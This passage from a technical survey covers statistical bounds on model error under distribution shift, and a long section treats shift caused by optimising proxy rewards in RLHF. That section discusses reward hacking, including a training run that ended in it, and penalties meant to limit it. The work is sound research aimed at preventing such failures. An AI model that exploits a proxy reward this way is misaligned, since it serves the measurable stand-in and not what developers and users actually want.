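with probability at least δ. The proof uses an input that the reference sample may miss altogether. Take κ² = 4, n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05. An input can then make up 0.115% of P and 6% of Q, and with probability 10% none of the 2,000 samples contains it. When that happens, the data are the same whether the model is always right or always wrong on this input. The two cases differ by 0.06 in the error under Q, so any single estimate is off by at least 0.03 in one of them.

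Plain weighting falls short of this limit at high confidence. For any δ below about 0.37, and n not too small, there is a shift for which its error is at least √((κ² − 1)/(e·δ·n)) with probability δ, where e ≈ 2.718. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 makes that expression seven times larger, while the best possible margin grows only by a factor of 1.5. This happens because a rare input with a huge weight throws the estimate far off if it appears once in the sample. Self-normalising doesn't fix this.

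For a non-negative loss, such an accident makes the estimate too high. This does not invalidate an upper limit on error, which is why the one-sided margin in the table needs only κ² and ln(1/δ). The result of Metelli and colleagues matters more for differences between models and for rewards, where errors in either direction can mislead.

Their remedy is to shrink the weights smoothly. In the simplest version, w becomes

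w / (1 − λ + λ·w)

which never exceeds 1/λ and leaves a weight of 1 unchanged. With λ = √(2·ln(1/δ)/(κ²n)) the margin is (7/3)·√(2κ²·ln(1/δ)/n), the best possible rate up to a constant. The constant is not small: in the running example λ is 0.053 and the margin is 0.13, more than twice Hoeffding's. When κ is unknown, they choose λ from the data, but the guarantee for that version also requires a finite average of w³.

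They tested the estimators on a shift from a standard normal distribution to one with mean 0.5 and variance 1.9, for which κ² is 27.9. The task was to estimate the average of 100·cos(2πx). With 1,000 samples, the mean absolute error was 5.8 for plain weighting, 4.2 for clipping and 2.1 for smooth shrinkage with λ chosen from the data.

However, the test favors shrinkage. The cosine averages almost exactly zero under both distributions, so pulling the weights toward 1 adds almost no bias. An unweighted average, which ignores the shift, would have a mean absolute error of about 1.8, lower than that of every method tested. The experiment shows that shrinkage controls the variance, but not how well it balances variance against bias.

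A similar limit holds for conformal prediction, which widens or narrows a model's prediction intervals until they contain the right answer at a chosen rate on calibration data. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* measures how far the actual coverage is from the target when w is known. For the shift to a single input described earlier, the best achievable expected error lies between

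c·√((1 + χ²)/n) and 1.5·√((1 + χ²)/n)

and the standard weighted method attains this rate. For 90% intervals c is about 0.031, so the two limits differ by a factor of 48. They settle how the error depends on χ² and n but leave its actual size open.

If Q is instead spread evenly over K inputs and each needs its own threshold, the rate becomes √((1 + χ²)·K/n). With 2,000 samples, κ² = 20 and K = 25, each input gets an average of four useful calibration samples. Coverage averaged over the inputs may still be close to 90%, because errors on different inputs can cancel.

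### When the ratio is an estimate

Everything so far in this section takes w as known. With an estimate ŵ in its place, Enabe and Provasi split the gap between the true error and the weighted average into two parts:

E_P[(w − ŵ)·g] + (E_P[ŵ·g] − weighted average)

The first part is a bias that remains however many labelled samples there are, unless ŵ improves. By Cauchy–Schwarz, it is at most the root mean square error of ŵ times the root mean square of g, both under P. The second part is sampling error, which shrinks with more data.

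Suppose the ratio model in the running example does not distinguish uncommon inputs from rare ones and gives both a weight of 0.40/0.30 = 1.33. The weighted average then converges to 0.065 instead of 0.076, a bias larger than the standard error from 2,000 samples. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the bias is 0.163 × 0.232 = 0.038. Using this bound requires a bound on the error of ŵ, and, as with κ, the data alone cannot provide one.

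Enabe and Provasi train a neural network to estimate w under constraints that the true ratio satisfies. The estimate's average under P must be 1, and weighted averages of chosen features under P must match their averages under Q. The faulty ratio above passes the first check, since 0.60 + 0.40 = 1. It would fail the second only if the chosen features included the share of rare inputs, for which it gives 6.7% instead of 10%.

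Doubly robust estimation reduces the bias by adding a second model, which predicts the loss from the input. One averages its predictions over unlabelled inputs from Q, then adds the weighted average of its errors on the labelled reference data. The remaining bias is

E_P[(ŵ − w)·(g − ĝ)]

where ĝ is the predicted loss. It is zero if either model is exactly right. Suppose ĝ is correct for common and uncommon inputs but predicts an error rate of 30% for rare ones instead of 40%. Averaging ĝ over Q gives 0.066, and weighting with the faulty ratio gives 0.065. Combining the two gives 0.0727, which cuts the bias from about 0.010 to 0.003.

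*Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (Lee and Ma, 2025) proves the first finite-sample bounds for training a model this way. The leading term is four times the product of the two root mean square errors, whereas the corresponding bound for plain weighting includes the ratio's error as a separate term. If both errors shrink like n^(−1/4), their product shrinks like n^(−1/2), so the leading term can be small even when both models are mediocre. The theorem assumes that the model class contains the true regression function and that ŵ is bounded, but the true ratio need not be. The bound on ŵ multiplies the sampling terms.

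Lee and Ma also state a faster 1/n rate for correctly specified parametric models, regardless of how good the two preliminary estimates are. This can't be right as stated, because if ŵ is zero everywhere, the method ignores the labels and fits the preliminary regression, including its errors.

Enabe and Provasi then build a full certificate with a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the average error of a model drawn at random from a distribution that may depend on the data. The penalty is the KL divergence of that distribution from one fixed in advance. Their final version holds simultaneously at all sample sizes above a minimum, so a team can check it repeatedly and stop at any time. This loosens the bound by a factor that grows only like √(ln ln n).

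In a pre-registered test that included real tabular data, one of the fixed-sample certificates covered the true error less often than guaranteed. Coverage across the data splits varied with the size of the shift in the labels, and Enabe and Provasi conclude that the failure came from the assumption of covariate shift rather than from the certificate. The diagnosis is convincing, but it required labels from Q, which a user relying on such a certificate would not have.

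## When the shift is caused by optimising a proxy

In the cases so far, the shift came from outside, such as from new applicants or a different hospital. Developers also cause shifts by training a model, or selecting among its outputs, to score well on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy is usually a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response. P is then the distribution of outputs before optimisation, and Q is the distribution after it.

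Developers who cause a shift know the rule behind it, so they can often calculate the ratio norm κ exactly, or add a penalty that keeps it small, instead of estimating or assuming it. But this kind of shift also favours responses that the proxy overrates. Of two equally good responses, the one the proxy overrates more gets the higher score, so selection makes it more common. If g is the amount by which the proxy overrates a response, w and g tend to rise together. The centred bound allows for a perfect correlation between them, which is usually pessimistic for an accidental shift but less so here.

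### Best-of-n and top-fraction sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n independent responses to a prompt from a reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let u be a response's rank, meaning the share of reference responses that score lower. If ties have probability zero, u is uniform between 0 and 1 under P. The winner's rank is below u only if all n ranks are, which has probability uⁿ. The derivative of uⁿ is the density of the winner's rank, and since the density under P is 1, it is also the density ratio:

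w = n·u^(n−1)

Averaging w² over P gives

κ² = ∫₀¹ n²·u^(2n−2) du = n²/(2n − 1)

so κ = n/√(2n − 1) and χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Even the best of 2 has a χ² of 0.33, more than four times that of the running example. For the best of 16, χ² is 7.26 and κ is 2.87. The result holds for each prompt separately, so it also holds for any mix of prompts.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the χ² formula above as an upper bound, which is exact when the score is continuous and no two responses share it. Ties can make the true value much smaller. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) considers a model with two equally likely responses, one of which scores higher. The best-of-n policy's KL divergence from the reference never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69, whereas ln n − (n − 1)/n, which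 earlier papers had treated as exact, grows without limit. In the same example, χ² stays below 1, although the formula above gives 7.26 for n = 16.

This error doesn't invalidate a certificate, because no rule for picking one of n independent draws can have a larger χ² than the formula gives. This follows because the chosen draw falls in a set of probability p with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The same limit directly bounds the rate of harmful responses. If 0.1% of reference responses are harmful, at most 1.6% of best-of-16 responses are, even if the proxy scores harmful responses highest. For n = 1,000 the limit is 63%.

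Another method is to sample at random from the top fraction q of responses by proxy score. Q is then P restricted to a set of probability q, so κ = 1/√q by the earlier formula for conditional distributions. Sampling from the top 12% gives about the same κ as taking the best of 16.

### A lower bound on the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r > 0 under P. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy until the true reward is lower than it was under P. If Q has a density with respect to P, and each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under P, their theorem is

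true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r

The proof applies the centred bound to one well-chosen function:

1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under P. Call the proxy S and the true reward T, so that E_P[S·T] = r.
2. Let g = S − r·T. Its mean under P is 0 and its variance is 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r².
3. By the centred bound, E_Q[S] − r·E_Q[T] ≤ √((1 − r²)·χ²). Rearranging gives the theorem.

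The correlation r is measured only under the reference distribution, so people can estimate it by grading a sample of reference outputs. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that if a reward model's mean squared error under P is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. Their argument gives the stronger lower bound √(1 − ε), so an error of 19% of the variance is small enough to ensure that r is at least 0.9.

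Suppose the proxy score is normally distributed under P. The best of 16 scores 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average, and √χ² is 2.69. At r = 0.9 the guaranteed gain is (1.77 − 0.436 × 2.69)/0.9 = 0.66 standard deviations. At r = 0.7 it is −0.23, so the theorem doesn't rule out a loss.

| n | κ | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.9 | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.7 | True gain if jointly normal, r = 0.9 |
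|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.03 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 2.87 | 1.77 | 0.66 | −0.23 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 7.09 | 2.51 | −0.61 | −3.58 | 2.26 |

If the proxy and the true reward are jointly normal, the true gain is r times the proxy gain, or 1.59 for n = 16 and r = 0.9. The guarantee is much lower because a correlation barely constrains the few responses with extreme scores, which are the ones best-of-n selects. At r = 0.9 the guarantee peaks at 0.71 for n = 9 and turns negative before n = 60, because the proxy gain grows very slowly with n while √χ² grows like √(n/2).

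Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation r:

true gain ≥ r·(proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

For n = 16, this raises the guarantee from 0.66 to 0.70 at r = 0.9, and from −0.23 to −0.22 at r = 0.7. The improvement never changes the guarantee's sign, because the old and new guarantees are each positive exactly when the proxy gain exceeds √((1 − r²)·χ²). For the best of 16, that requires a correlation r above 0.755.

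The true reward that attains the exact limit at r = 0.9 rises with the proxy score up to about the 85th percentile, where it is 1.24 standard deviations above its mean. It then falls to 0.24 standard deviations above the mean at the 99th percentile. A sample of a few hundred graded reference responses might not reveal this fall, because it would contain only a handful from the top 1%.

### KL and χ² penalties

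RLHF normally limits the shift by penalising the KL divergence of the policy (the rule by which a model chooses its outputs). The policy that maximises the proxy minus β times the KL divergence has a density ratio proportional to exp(score/β). With a χ² penalty, the ratio is instead linear in the score and cut off at zero. This is the same shape as the worst-case density in the tightness section, with the proxy in place of the error.

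The next table compares four ways of reaching the same proxy gain of 1.77 when scores are normal.

| Method | χ² | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 21.6 | −0.29 |
| Top 9.8% | 9.2 | 0.49 |
| Best of 16 | 7.26 | 0.66 |
| χ² penalty | 7.07 | 0.67 |

The KL penalty gives the lowest KL divergence, 1.56 against 1.84 for the best of 16, but its χ² is three times as large because the exponential ratio puts much more weight on the highest scores. Best-of-n is nearly as good as the χ² penalty here. If the rewards are jointly normal, all four methods have the same true gain of 1.59, so the choice of method matters only if the proxy is less reliable at extreme scores.

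*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) cites work by Thomas Kwa and colleagues showing that a KL penalty can fail when the proxy's errors have heavy tails. The centred bound rules out this failure when χ² is small and the errors have a known, finite variance under P.

### Penalising visited states instead of actions

When a system acts over many steps, its actions affect which situations it meets later. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore apply their theorem to the occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits, with later steps counting for less. Penalising only differences in actions, as RLHF does, can miss most of the shift.

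Their counterexample has a good state and a bad state that the policy can never leave. Suppose the base policy has a 1% chance per step of moving from good to bad and spends equal discounted time in each. Raising the probability to 2% changes the KL divergence between the action choices by only 0.004, but it cuts the good state's share of that time from a half to a third. If the proxy rewards the bad state, the penalised objective rises while the true reward falls. They prove that no penalty based on an f-divergence between action distributions avoids this problem in every environment.

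The experiments covered five environments. The glucose environment simulates patients with type 1 diabetes, and the policy chooses their insulin doses. The true reward measures health risk, while the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin. The base policy imitates a standard dosing controller. In the RLHF environment, the base policy is a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. The proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true reward.

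For each penalty they tried a range of strengths with five random seeds. The table gives the median true reward at the best strength.

| Training | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Traffic (thousands) | Gridworld | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.33 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
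| χ² on actions | −74.8 | −12.29 | −1.29 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on visited states and actions | −48.9 | −11.73 | −1.25 | 6.86 | same as actions |
| χ² on visited states and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 | 9.17 | same as actions |
| True reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | −0.93 | 8.54 | not run |

In the glucose environment, policies that chose similar actions led to very different blood sugar levels. Penalising actions therefore gave no improvement over the base policy, while penalising visited states and actions gave most of the improvement achieved by training on the true reward. Switching from KL to χ² made much less difference, except in the gridworld, where a robot waters tomatoes. When the penalty covered states alone, KL did better than χ² on pandemic policy, scoring −10.24 against −10.68.

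The two kinds of penalty are the same in RLHF, where a prompt leads to a single response, but not when a model acts over several turns and its environment responds. The average rewards for χ² and KL were close, but χ² was more consistent. With χ², the win rate against the base policy, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, ranged from 52% to 54% across seeds. With KL, it ranged from 12% to 54% because one run ended in reward hacking.

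These results show that the penalties can work, but they are not certificates. Choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, which a developer would not have, as Liu and colleagues point out. The density ratio also came from a discriminator, a classifier of the kind described earlier. To keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues limited the discriminator's effect on the reward and, when estimating χ², dropped the most extreme 1% of values in each tail, which contribute most to it.

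Liu and colleagues also found that the classifier received too few updates to learn the ratio well, so the trained policies still visited some states and actions that the base policy never did. Training the classifier for longer reduced these visits. Their own method achieved higher worst-case rewards, but it directly maximises the exact worst case above. Their evaluation left out runs that reached unseen states and actions, and reported the share of such visits separately. No finite bound covers those runs. In the pandemic and glucose environments the classifier found no unseen state-action pairs, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed rare ones.

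### How the norm grows over steps

The occupancy measure also avoids a problem with the distribution of whole runs, where the norms of independent steps multiply, as they do for independent inputs. A norm of 1.05 per step becomes 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131 over 100 steps.

If 5.4% of runs fail under P, the centred bound on the failure rate under Q is about 30, which is useless. But if 5.4% of individual steps fail, the bound on the average failure rate per step uses the norm of the occupancy measure, which is still 1.05, and so the bound is 0.054 + 0.32 × 0.226 = 0.126. The occupancy norm can also grow when steps depend on one another, but it never exceeds the norm for whole runs.

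Repeated selection compounds in the same way. Picking the better of two continuations at each of ten points in a response gives κ² = (4/3)¹⁰ = 17.8, about the same as taking the best of 35 complete responses. To keep κ for a 100-step run at 2.87, the value for best-of-16, the norm at each step must stay below about 1.011.

### χ² penalties in preference training

Many developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on pairs of responses that people have compared. The standard method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has a KL penalty built into its loss. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a variant called χPO, which replaces the logarithm of the density ratio in DPO with the ratio plus its logarithm. This amounts to penalising χ² and KL together.

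For rewards between 0 and R, the best policy under the KL penalty can have density ratios as high as exp(R/β). Under the combined penalty the ratio never exceeds 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

In one of the paper's examples, the reference model gives a safe response, with a reward of ½, half the time. With 1,000 training pairs, two rare responses each have a probability of 1 in 2,000. One has a reward of 1, and the other has a reward of 0, as do all remaining responses. With probability 14%, neither rare response appears in the training data, so the data can't show which is better. If training settles on the one with a reward of 0, then at β = 0.05 DPO gives it a probability of 96%, and the average true reward is 0.02. At the same β, χPO gives it a probability of 0.5%, and the average true reward is 0.50.

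DPO does better if the guess is lucky, averaging 0.98 while χPO still averages 0.50. If the two guesses are equally likely, both methods average 0.50 overall. In this example, χPO therefore protects against the worst case but does not improve the average.

In general, χPO falls short of any comparison policy by at most a multiple of κ/√n, where n is the number of training pairs and κ is the comparison policy's norm relative to the reference model. DPO's guarantee instead depends on the largest norm of any policy in the class. Huang and colleagues acknowledge two practical limits of the χPO result. First, the multiple contains a factor of exp(2R), about 22,000 for R = 5, which comes from the standard model of how people compare responses. Second, the best β depends on unobservable quantities, so it isn't clear how to choose it from data. Choosing β without them gives κ² in place of κ.

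Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the χ² penalty to selecting responses at inference time. Let ε be the reward model's root mean square error on reference responses. By the uncentred bound, the reward model's estimate of the average quality of a policy with norm κ is off by at most κ·ε. They prove that, for any given κ of at least 4, no method can in the worst case get closer than κ·ε/4 to the average quality of the best policy with that norm. The uncentred bound therefore depends on κ and ε in the right way here, up to a constant factor.

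Best-of-n does not always reach this limit. As n grows, it selects better responses but also exploits more of the reward model's errors, and the loss from those errors can grow like √n·ε. Even with the ideal n, the shortfall can shrink only like ε^(2/3), so reducing the reward model's error to an eighth may reduce the shortfall only to a quarter, not an eighth. Their alternative draws n responses and accepts or rejects each with a probability based on the χ²-penalised ratio. The penalty β limits the shift, and n affects only the amount of computation. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while that of their method did not fall. The ideal β again depends on unknown quantities.

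*SquareχPO* (2025) later extended χPO to preference data with privacy protection or corrupted labels. Other papers object to penalising the distribution of outputs at all. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) argues that such penalties restrict what training can achieve and don't address the internal processes that lead to reward hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead penalises the reward model's internal representation of responses, which is meant to leave the policy more freedom. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalises the size of the training gradient, to steer training towards policies for which the reward model is more accurate. It proposes fully replacing KL penalties with this method and notes that some training runs now use no KL penalty.

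The objections are mostly about KL penalties, but they apply at least as strongly to χ², which penalises large density ratios more heavily. A policy that produces responses the reference model almost never gives will have a large χ² even if those responses are excellent. Penalties on internal representations or gradients, by contrast, don't limit κ, so the correlated-proxy theorem gives no guarantee for policies trained with them unless someone also measures the shift in outputs.

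## Changed labels, repeated shifts and checks after deployment

Under concept shift, a bound based only on the density ratio of the inputs can fail completely. For example, a model might receive only two inputs, a and b, each as common under Q as under P. Under P the correct label is 0 for a and 1 for b, and the model gets both right. Under Q the labels swap, perhaps because someone redefined the classes. The input ratio is 1 everywhere, so κ is 1, χ² is 0 and the centred bound gives an error of exactly 0 under Q, although the actual error is 1.

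### The joint ratio

The bound's derivation still holds if the ratio covers inputs and labels together. In this example, no input-label pair occurs under both distributions, so no joint ratio exists and the bound doesn't apply. In a milder version, the model's predictions differ from 1% of labels under P and 99% under Q. The joint χ² is 97, and the centred bound gives 0.01 + 0.98 = 0.99, which is the true error under Q.

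In general, the joint norm is

κ² = E_P[w(x)² · (1 + χ²ₓ)]

where w is the input ratio and χ²ₓ is the chi-square divergence between the label distributions at x under Q and P. A change in labels therefore counts for more at inputs that have also become more common.

Suppose the shares in the running example shift as before, but the error rate on common inputs also rises from 2% to 10%. The error under Q is now 0.124, which exceeds the centred bound of 0.116 calculated from the input χ² of 0.0743. For mistakes on common inputs, χ²ₓ is 0.08²/(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.327. This raises the joint χ² to 0.242 and the bound to 0.165, which is above the actual error. Calculating the joint χ² requires labels from Q, so without them one has to assume an upper limit on it.

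*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, published in 2025, bounds the effect of both kinds of shift without a density ratio:

error under Q ≤ error under P + L_h·L′·S_cov + L·S_con

S_cov is essentially the Wasserstein distance between the input distributions. Computing it also produces a transport plan, which pairs inputs from P with nearby inputs from Q. S_con is the average Wasserstein distance between the label distributions of these pairs. L_h limits how fast the model's output changes with the input, and L′ and L limit how fast the loss changes with the output and the label. Because the paired inputs need not be identical, the bound also works when P and Q do not overlap. In the example with swapped labels and absolute error, S_cov is essentially 0, S_con is 1 and the bound is correctly 1.

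The estimators need labelled samples from both P and Q, and anyone who has those can bound the error under Q directly, without measuring the shift. The bound is more useful for explaining a failure, because it separates the part due to inputs from the part due to labels. In the paper's experiment, a network trained on one enzyme family predicted the stability of enzymes in 179 other families, and its errors mostly fell just below the estimated bounds.

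### Adding up successive shifts

A model in long use may go through several shifts, and a team may know only how much each month's inputs differ from the previous month's. These monthly values can't simply be added to bound the total shift, because neither κ nor √χ² obeys the triangle inequality. Suppose a normal distribution keeps its mean while its variance goes from 1 to 1.5 and then to 2.25. Each step has a κ of only 1.07, but κ from the first distribution to the last is infinite because the variance has more than doubled.

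There are two valid approaches. One is to calculate the ratio directly from the first distribution to the last. The other is to apply the centred bound to each step and add the results:

|E_{P_k}[g] − E_{P_0}[g]| ≤ Σ √(χ²(P_i‖P_{i−1}) · Var_{P_{i−1}}(g))

Each term uses the variance just before its step. In the next table, the mix of inputs from the running example shifts three times while the error rates of the three kinds of input stay fixed. The function g gives the error rate for each kind.

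| Step | New shares (common, uncommon, rare) | χ² of the step | Standard deviation before it | Limit on the change | True error after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.0743 | 0.083 | 0.0227 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.35, 0.15 | 0.0500 | 0.111 | 0.0249 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.0438 | 0.130 | 0.0272 | 0.120 |

The three limits add up to 0.075, so the final error is at most 0.054 + 0.075 = 0.129. The direct χ² from the first distribution to the last is 0.669, far more than the sum of the three steps' χ² values, and it gives a bound of 0.122. Both bounds are valid, but using the original standard deviation of 0.083 for every step would give 0.113, which is below the true error of 0.120, because the spread of error rates grows as rare inputs become more common.

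For 0-1 mistakes, the variances in later steps depend on unknown error rates, but the upper limit on the error rate from one step can be used to bound the variance in the next, as long as that limit is below one half. After three steps this gives a limit of 0.269, while the direct ratio gives a tighter one of 0.239. The stepwise calculation is useful when the direct ratio is infinite or unknown.

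Other measures of shift are easier to combine. Total variation distances add, so the error here is at most 0.054 + 0.30 = 0.354. Maximum ratios multiply, and the three steps have maximum ratios of 2, 1.5 and 1.33, so the overall ratio is at most 4 and the error is at most 4 × 0.054 = 0.216.

### How much past data to keep

If the distribution drifts a little with every example, old labelled data become less relevant, but using only recent data leaves a small sample. Mohri and Muñoz Medina, in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, measure drift by the discrepancy, the largest change in expected loss between two distributions for any model in a class. The discrepancy obeys the triangle inequality, so the drift over several steps is at most the sum of the drifts at each step. Their proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, which allows independent samples to come from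 different distributions.

For one fixed model whose error changes by at most Δ per example, their argument gives

current error ≤ average over the last r examples + (r + 1)·Δ/2 + √(ln(1/δ)/(2r))

The second term grows with r and the third shrinks. With Δ = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, the best r is about 530, and the two terms add up to 0.080. Keeping either 100 or 2,000 examples would give 0.127. The smallest total is proportional to Δ^(1/3), so drift has to be eight times slower to halve it. The error of a model trained on drifting data follows the same rule and is proportional to (dΔ)^(1/3), where d measures the complexity of the model class. Earlier work by Rakesh Barve and Philip Long showed that no method can improve on this rate in general.

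Δ is unknown in practice. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives an algorithm that chooses r without it. The algorithm starts with the latest example and keeps doubling the window. At each stage it compares averages over the last r and the last 2r examples, and it stops when they differ by more than sampling error can explain. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the best guarantee available when the drift is known.

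This solves the choice of window but doesn't certify the error, because the guarantee still contains the unknown drift. The proof also multiplies the sampling error by 21. If the distribution changed just before the latest example, comparing past windows could not reveal it.

### New regimes and models that change their own data

Some environments switch between a few states instead of drifting. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* considers a calm state and a crisis state. If crises make up a share π of the reference data and p of the future data, the change in error is exactly

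(p − π) · (error in crises − error in calm periods)

For example, if crises go from 5% to 15% of the data and the model's error is 4% in calm periods and 30% in crises, the average error rises by 2.6 percentage points.

p is hard to predict. The paper uses 25 years of data from ten stock indices to test a penalty based on this formula. The penalty's rank correlation with the change in error was 0.73 when calculated using the actual future share of crises, but 0.08, indistinguishable from zero, when calculated using only the training data. Part of the higher correlation arises because the paper calculates both the penalty and the change in error from the same change in crisis share. The lower correlation is more informative. A classifier could tell calm periods from crises almost perfectly, but this didn't help predict when the next crisis would come.

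Long-lasting states also reduce the amount of independent data. Suppose a crisis has a 1% chance of starting on any calm day and a 4% chance of ending on any crisis day. The paper's method then yields only ten nearly independent blocks from 2,000 days of data. If the reference data contain no crises, adding more calm days can't help, because calm data are compatible with very different crises.

A model can also cause the shift by influencing the people it makes predictions about. An employment agency, for example, may offer job training to people who a model predicts will stay unemployed, which may then help them find work. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) bounds the resulting error for models whose predictions affect the training sample, the wider population or both. The bounds grow with the share of people who react. They also grow with each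 round of retraining, exponentially if the reactions are strong enough.

They illustrate this with German records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3%. Treating these changes as reactions, they find that the model's loss on new people exceeds its training loss by at most 0.30 with 95% probability. Reactions account for 0.29 of this and sampling for 0.01. The limit is loose, since always predicting a probability of one half gives a total loss of only 0.69. For 0-1 loss, a simpler argument shows that the error rate can't rise by more than 0.03 if 3% of people react.

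If how people react is unknown, Rodemann and colleagues get the tightest bound for the original model, before it is retrained on data that its predictions have changed. The later data still help estimate how many people will react.

### McDiarmid's inequality as a drift detector

Since a certificate rests on assumptions about the future, it makes sense to check the error rate once labels arrive. Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet (2017), in *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, do this with a sliding window of recent predictions. Each correct prediction counts as 1 and each mistake as 0, and recent predictions get slightly more weight. The detector compares the weighted average with the highest value so far and raises an alarm if it has fallen by at least

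ε = √(Σvᵢ² · ln(1/δ) / 2)

where the weights vᵢ add up to 1. This is McDiarmid's margin, because changing one prediction from right to wrong changes the average by vᵢ.

By default δ is 10⁻⁶, so accuracy must fall by about 53 percentage points to cause an alarm with a window of 25, and by about 27 with a window of 100. These thresholds suit large, sudden changes. In one simulated stream, the correct labels reversed every 20,000 examples, and the detector detected the change after 39 examples on average. A similar detector with equal weights took 41 examples but raised about half as many false alarms. Neither is likely to detect the rise from 5.4% to 7.6% in the running example. The window would need about 14,000 predictions for the threshold to be that small.

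The value of δ is also not the probability of a false alarm, because McDiarmid's inequality bounds the gap between an average and its expectation, while the detector compares two averages that both vary by chance. For two fixed windows that don't overlap, the same threshold guarantees only that the false-alarm probability is at most √δ, or 0.001. The detector also chooses the highest average from the whole history and repeats the comparison after every prediction, which makes false alarms more likely.

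### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single use. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that someone who runs such a test every day for a year on a stable model will almost certainly get a false alarm. If the daily tests use separate data, the expected number of false alarms is about 18, and the chance of having none is less than one in 100 million. Tests that reuse all the data so far are correlated, so false alarms accumulate more slowly, but one is still certain if testing continues indefinitely.

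In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show the effect in a simulation. They calculate a standard 90% lower limit for the average of a stream of zeros and ones. When they check the limit once, it is wrong about 10% of the time, as intended. When they recalculate it as data arrive, the chance that it has been wrong at least once quickly exceeds 10%.

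Dividing the failure probability among the checks accounts for repeated testing, but it can waste much of the data. Suppose the first check gets δ/2, the second δ/4 and so on, with 25 new examples each time. Hoeffding's margin at check i is √((i·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(50i)), which never falls below √(ln 2/50) ≈ 0.118 however long the monitoring lasts. Shares proportional to 1/i² let the margin shrink toward zero, but it is still wider than necessary because the calculation ignores the overlap between tests.

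### Tests that stay valid at every check

Anytime-valid tests control the probability of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often someone checks the results. Many of them track the capital of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and bets that the error rate is too high. If the error rate is acceptable, every bet is fair or unfavourable, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If the test raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the model's lifetime.

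To test whether the error rate exceeds 0.10, for example, one can multiply the capital by 1.24 after each mistake and by 0.973 after each correct prediction. At an error rate of 0.10 the expected factor is 0.10 × 1.24 + 0.90 × 0.973 ≈ 1, and at lower rates it is below 1. At the error rate of 0.124 from the concept-shift example, the capital typically reaches 20 after about 1,000 labelled predictions. At an error rate of 0.20, with bets chosen for that rate, about 70 predictions are enough. The bets may change over time, but each must depend only on earlier data.

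Podkopaev and Ramdas use this kind of method to test whether the error after deployment exceeds the reference error by more than a tolerance. They calculate an upper limit on the reference error once, and a lower limit on the error after deployment that is valid at all times. They raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance, so harmless shifts rarely trigger it. In a test on corrupted images of handwritten digits with a tolerance of ten percentage points, only moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although people would probably find that corruption the easiest to ignore.

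The threshold can also be a fixed number, such as a certificate. Suppose a team monitors the running example with a threshold of 0.129, the best certificate for 0-1 mistakes. If the certificate and the test each fail with probability 5%, and the certificate's assumptions are true, the probability of an alarm is at most 10%. An alarm is therefore good evidence that an assumption is false, for instance because χ² is larger than expected or the labels have changed.

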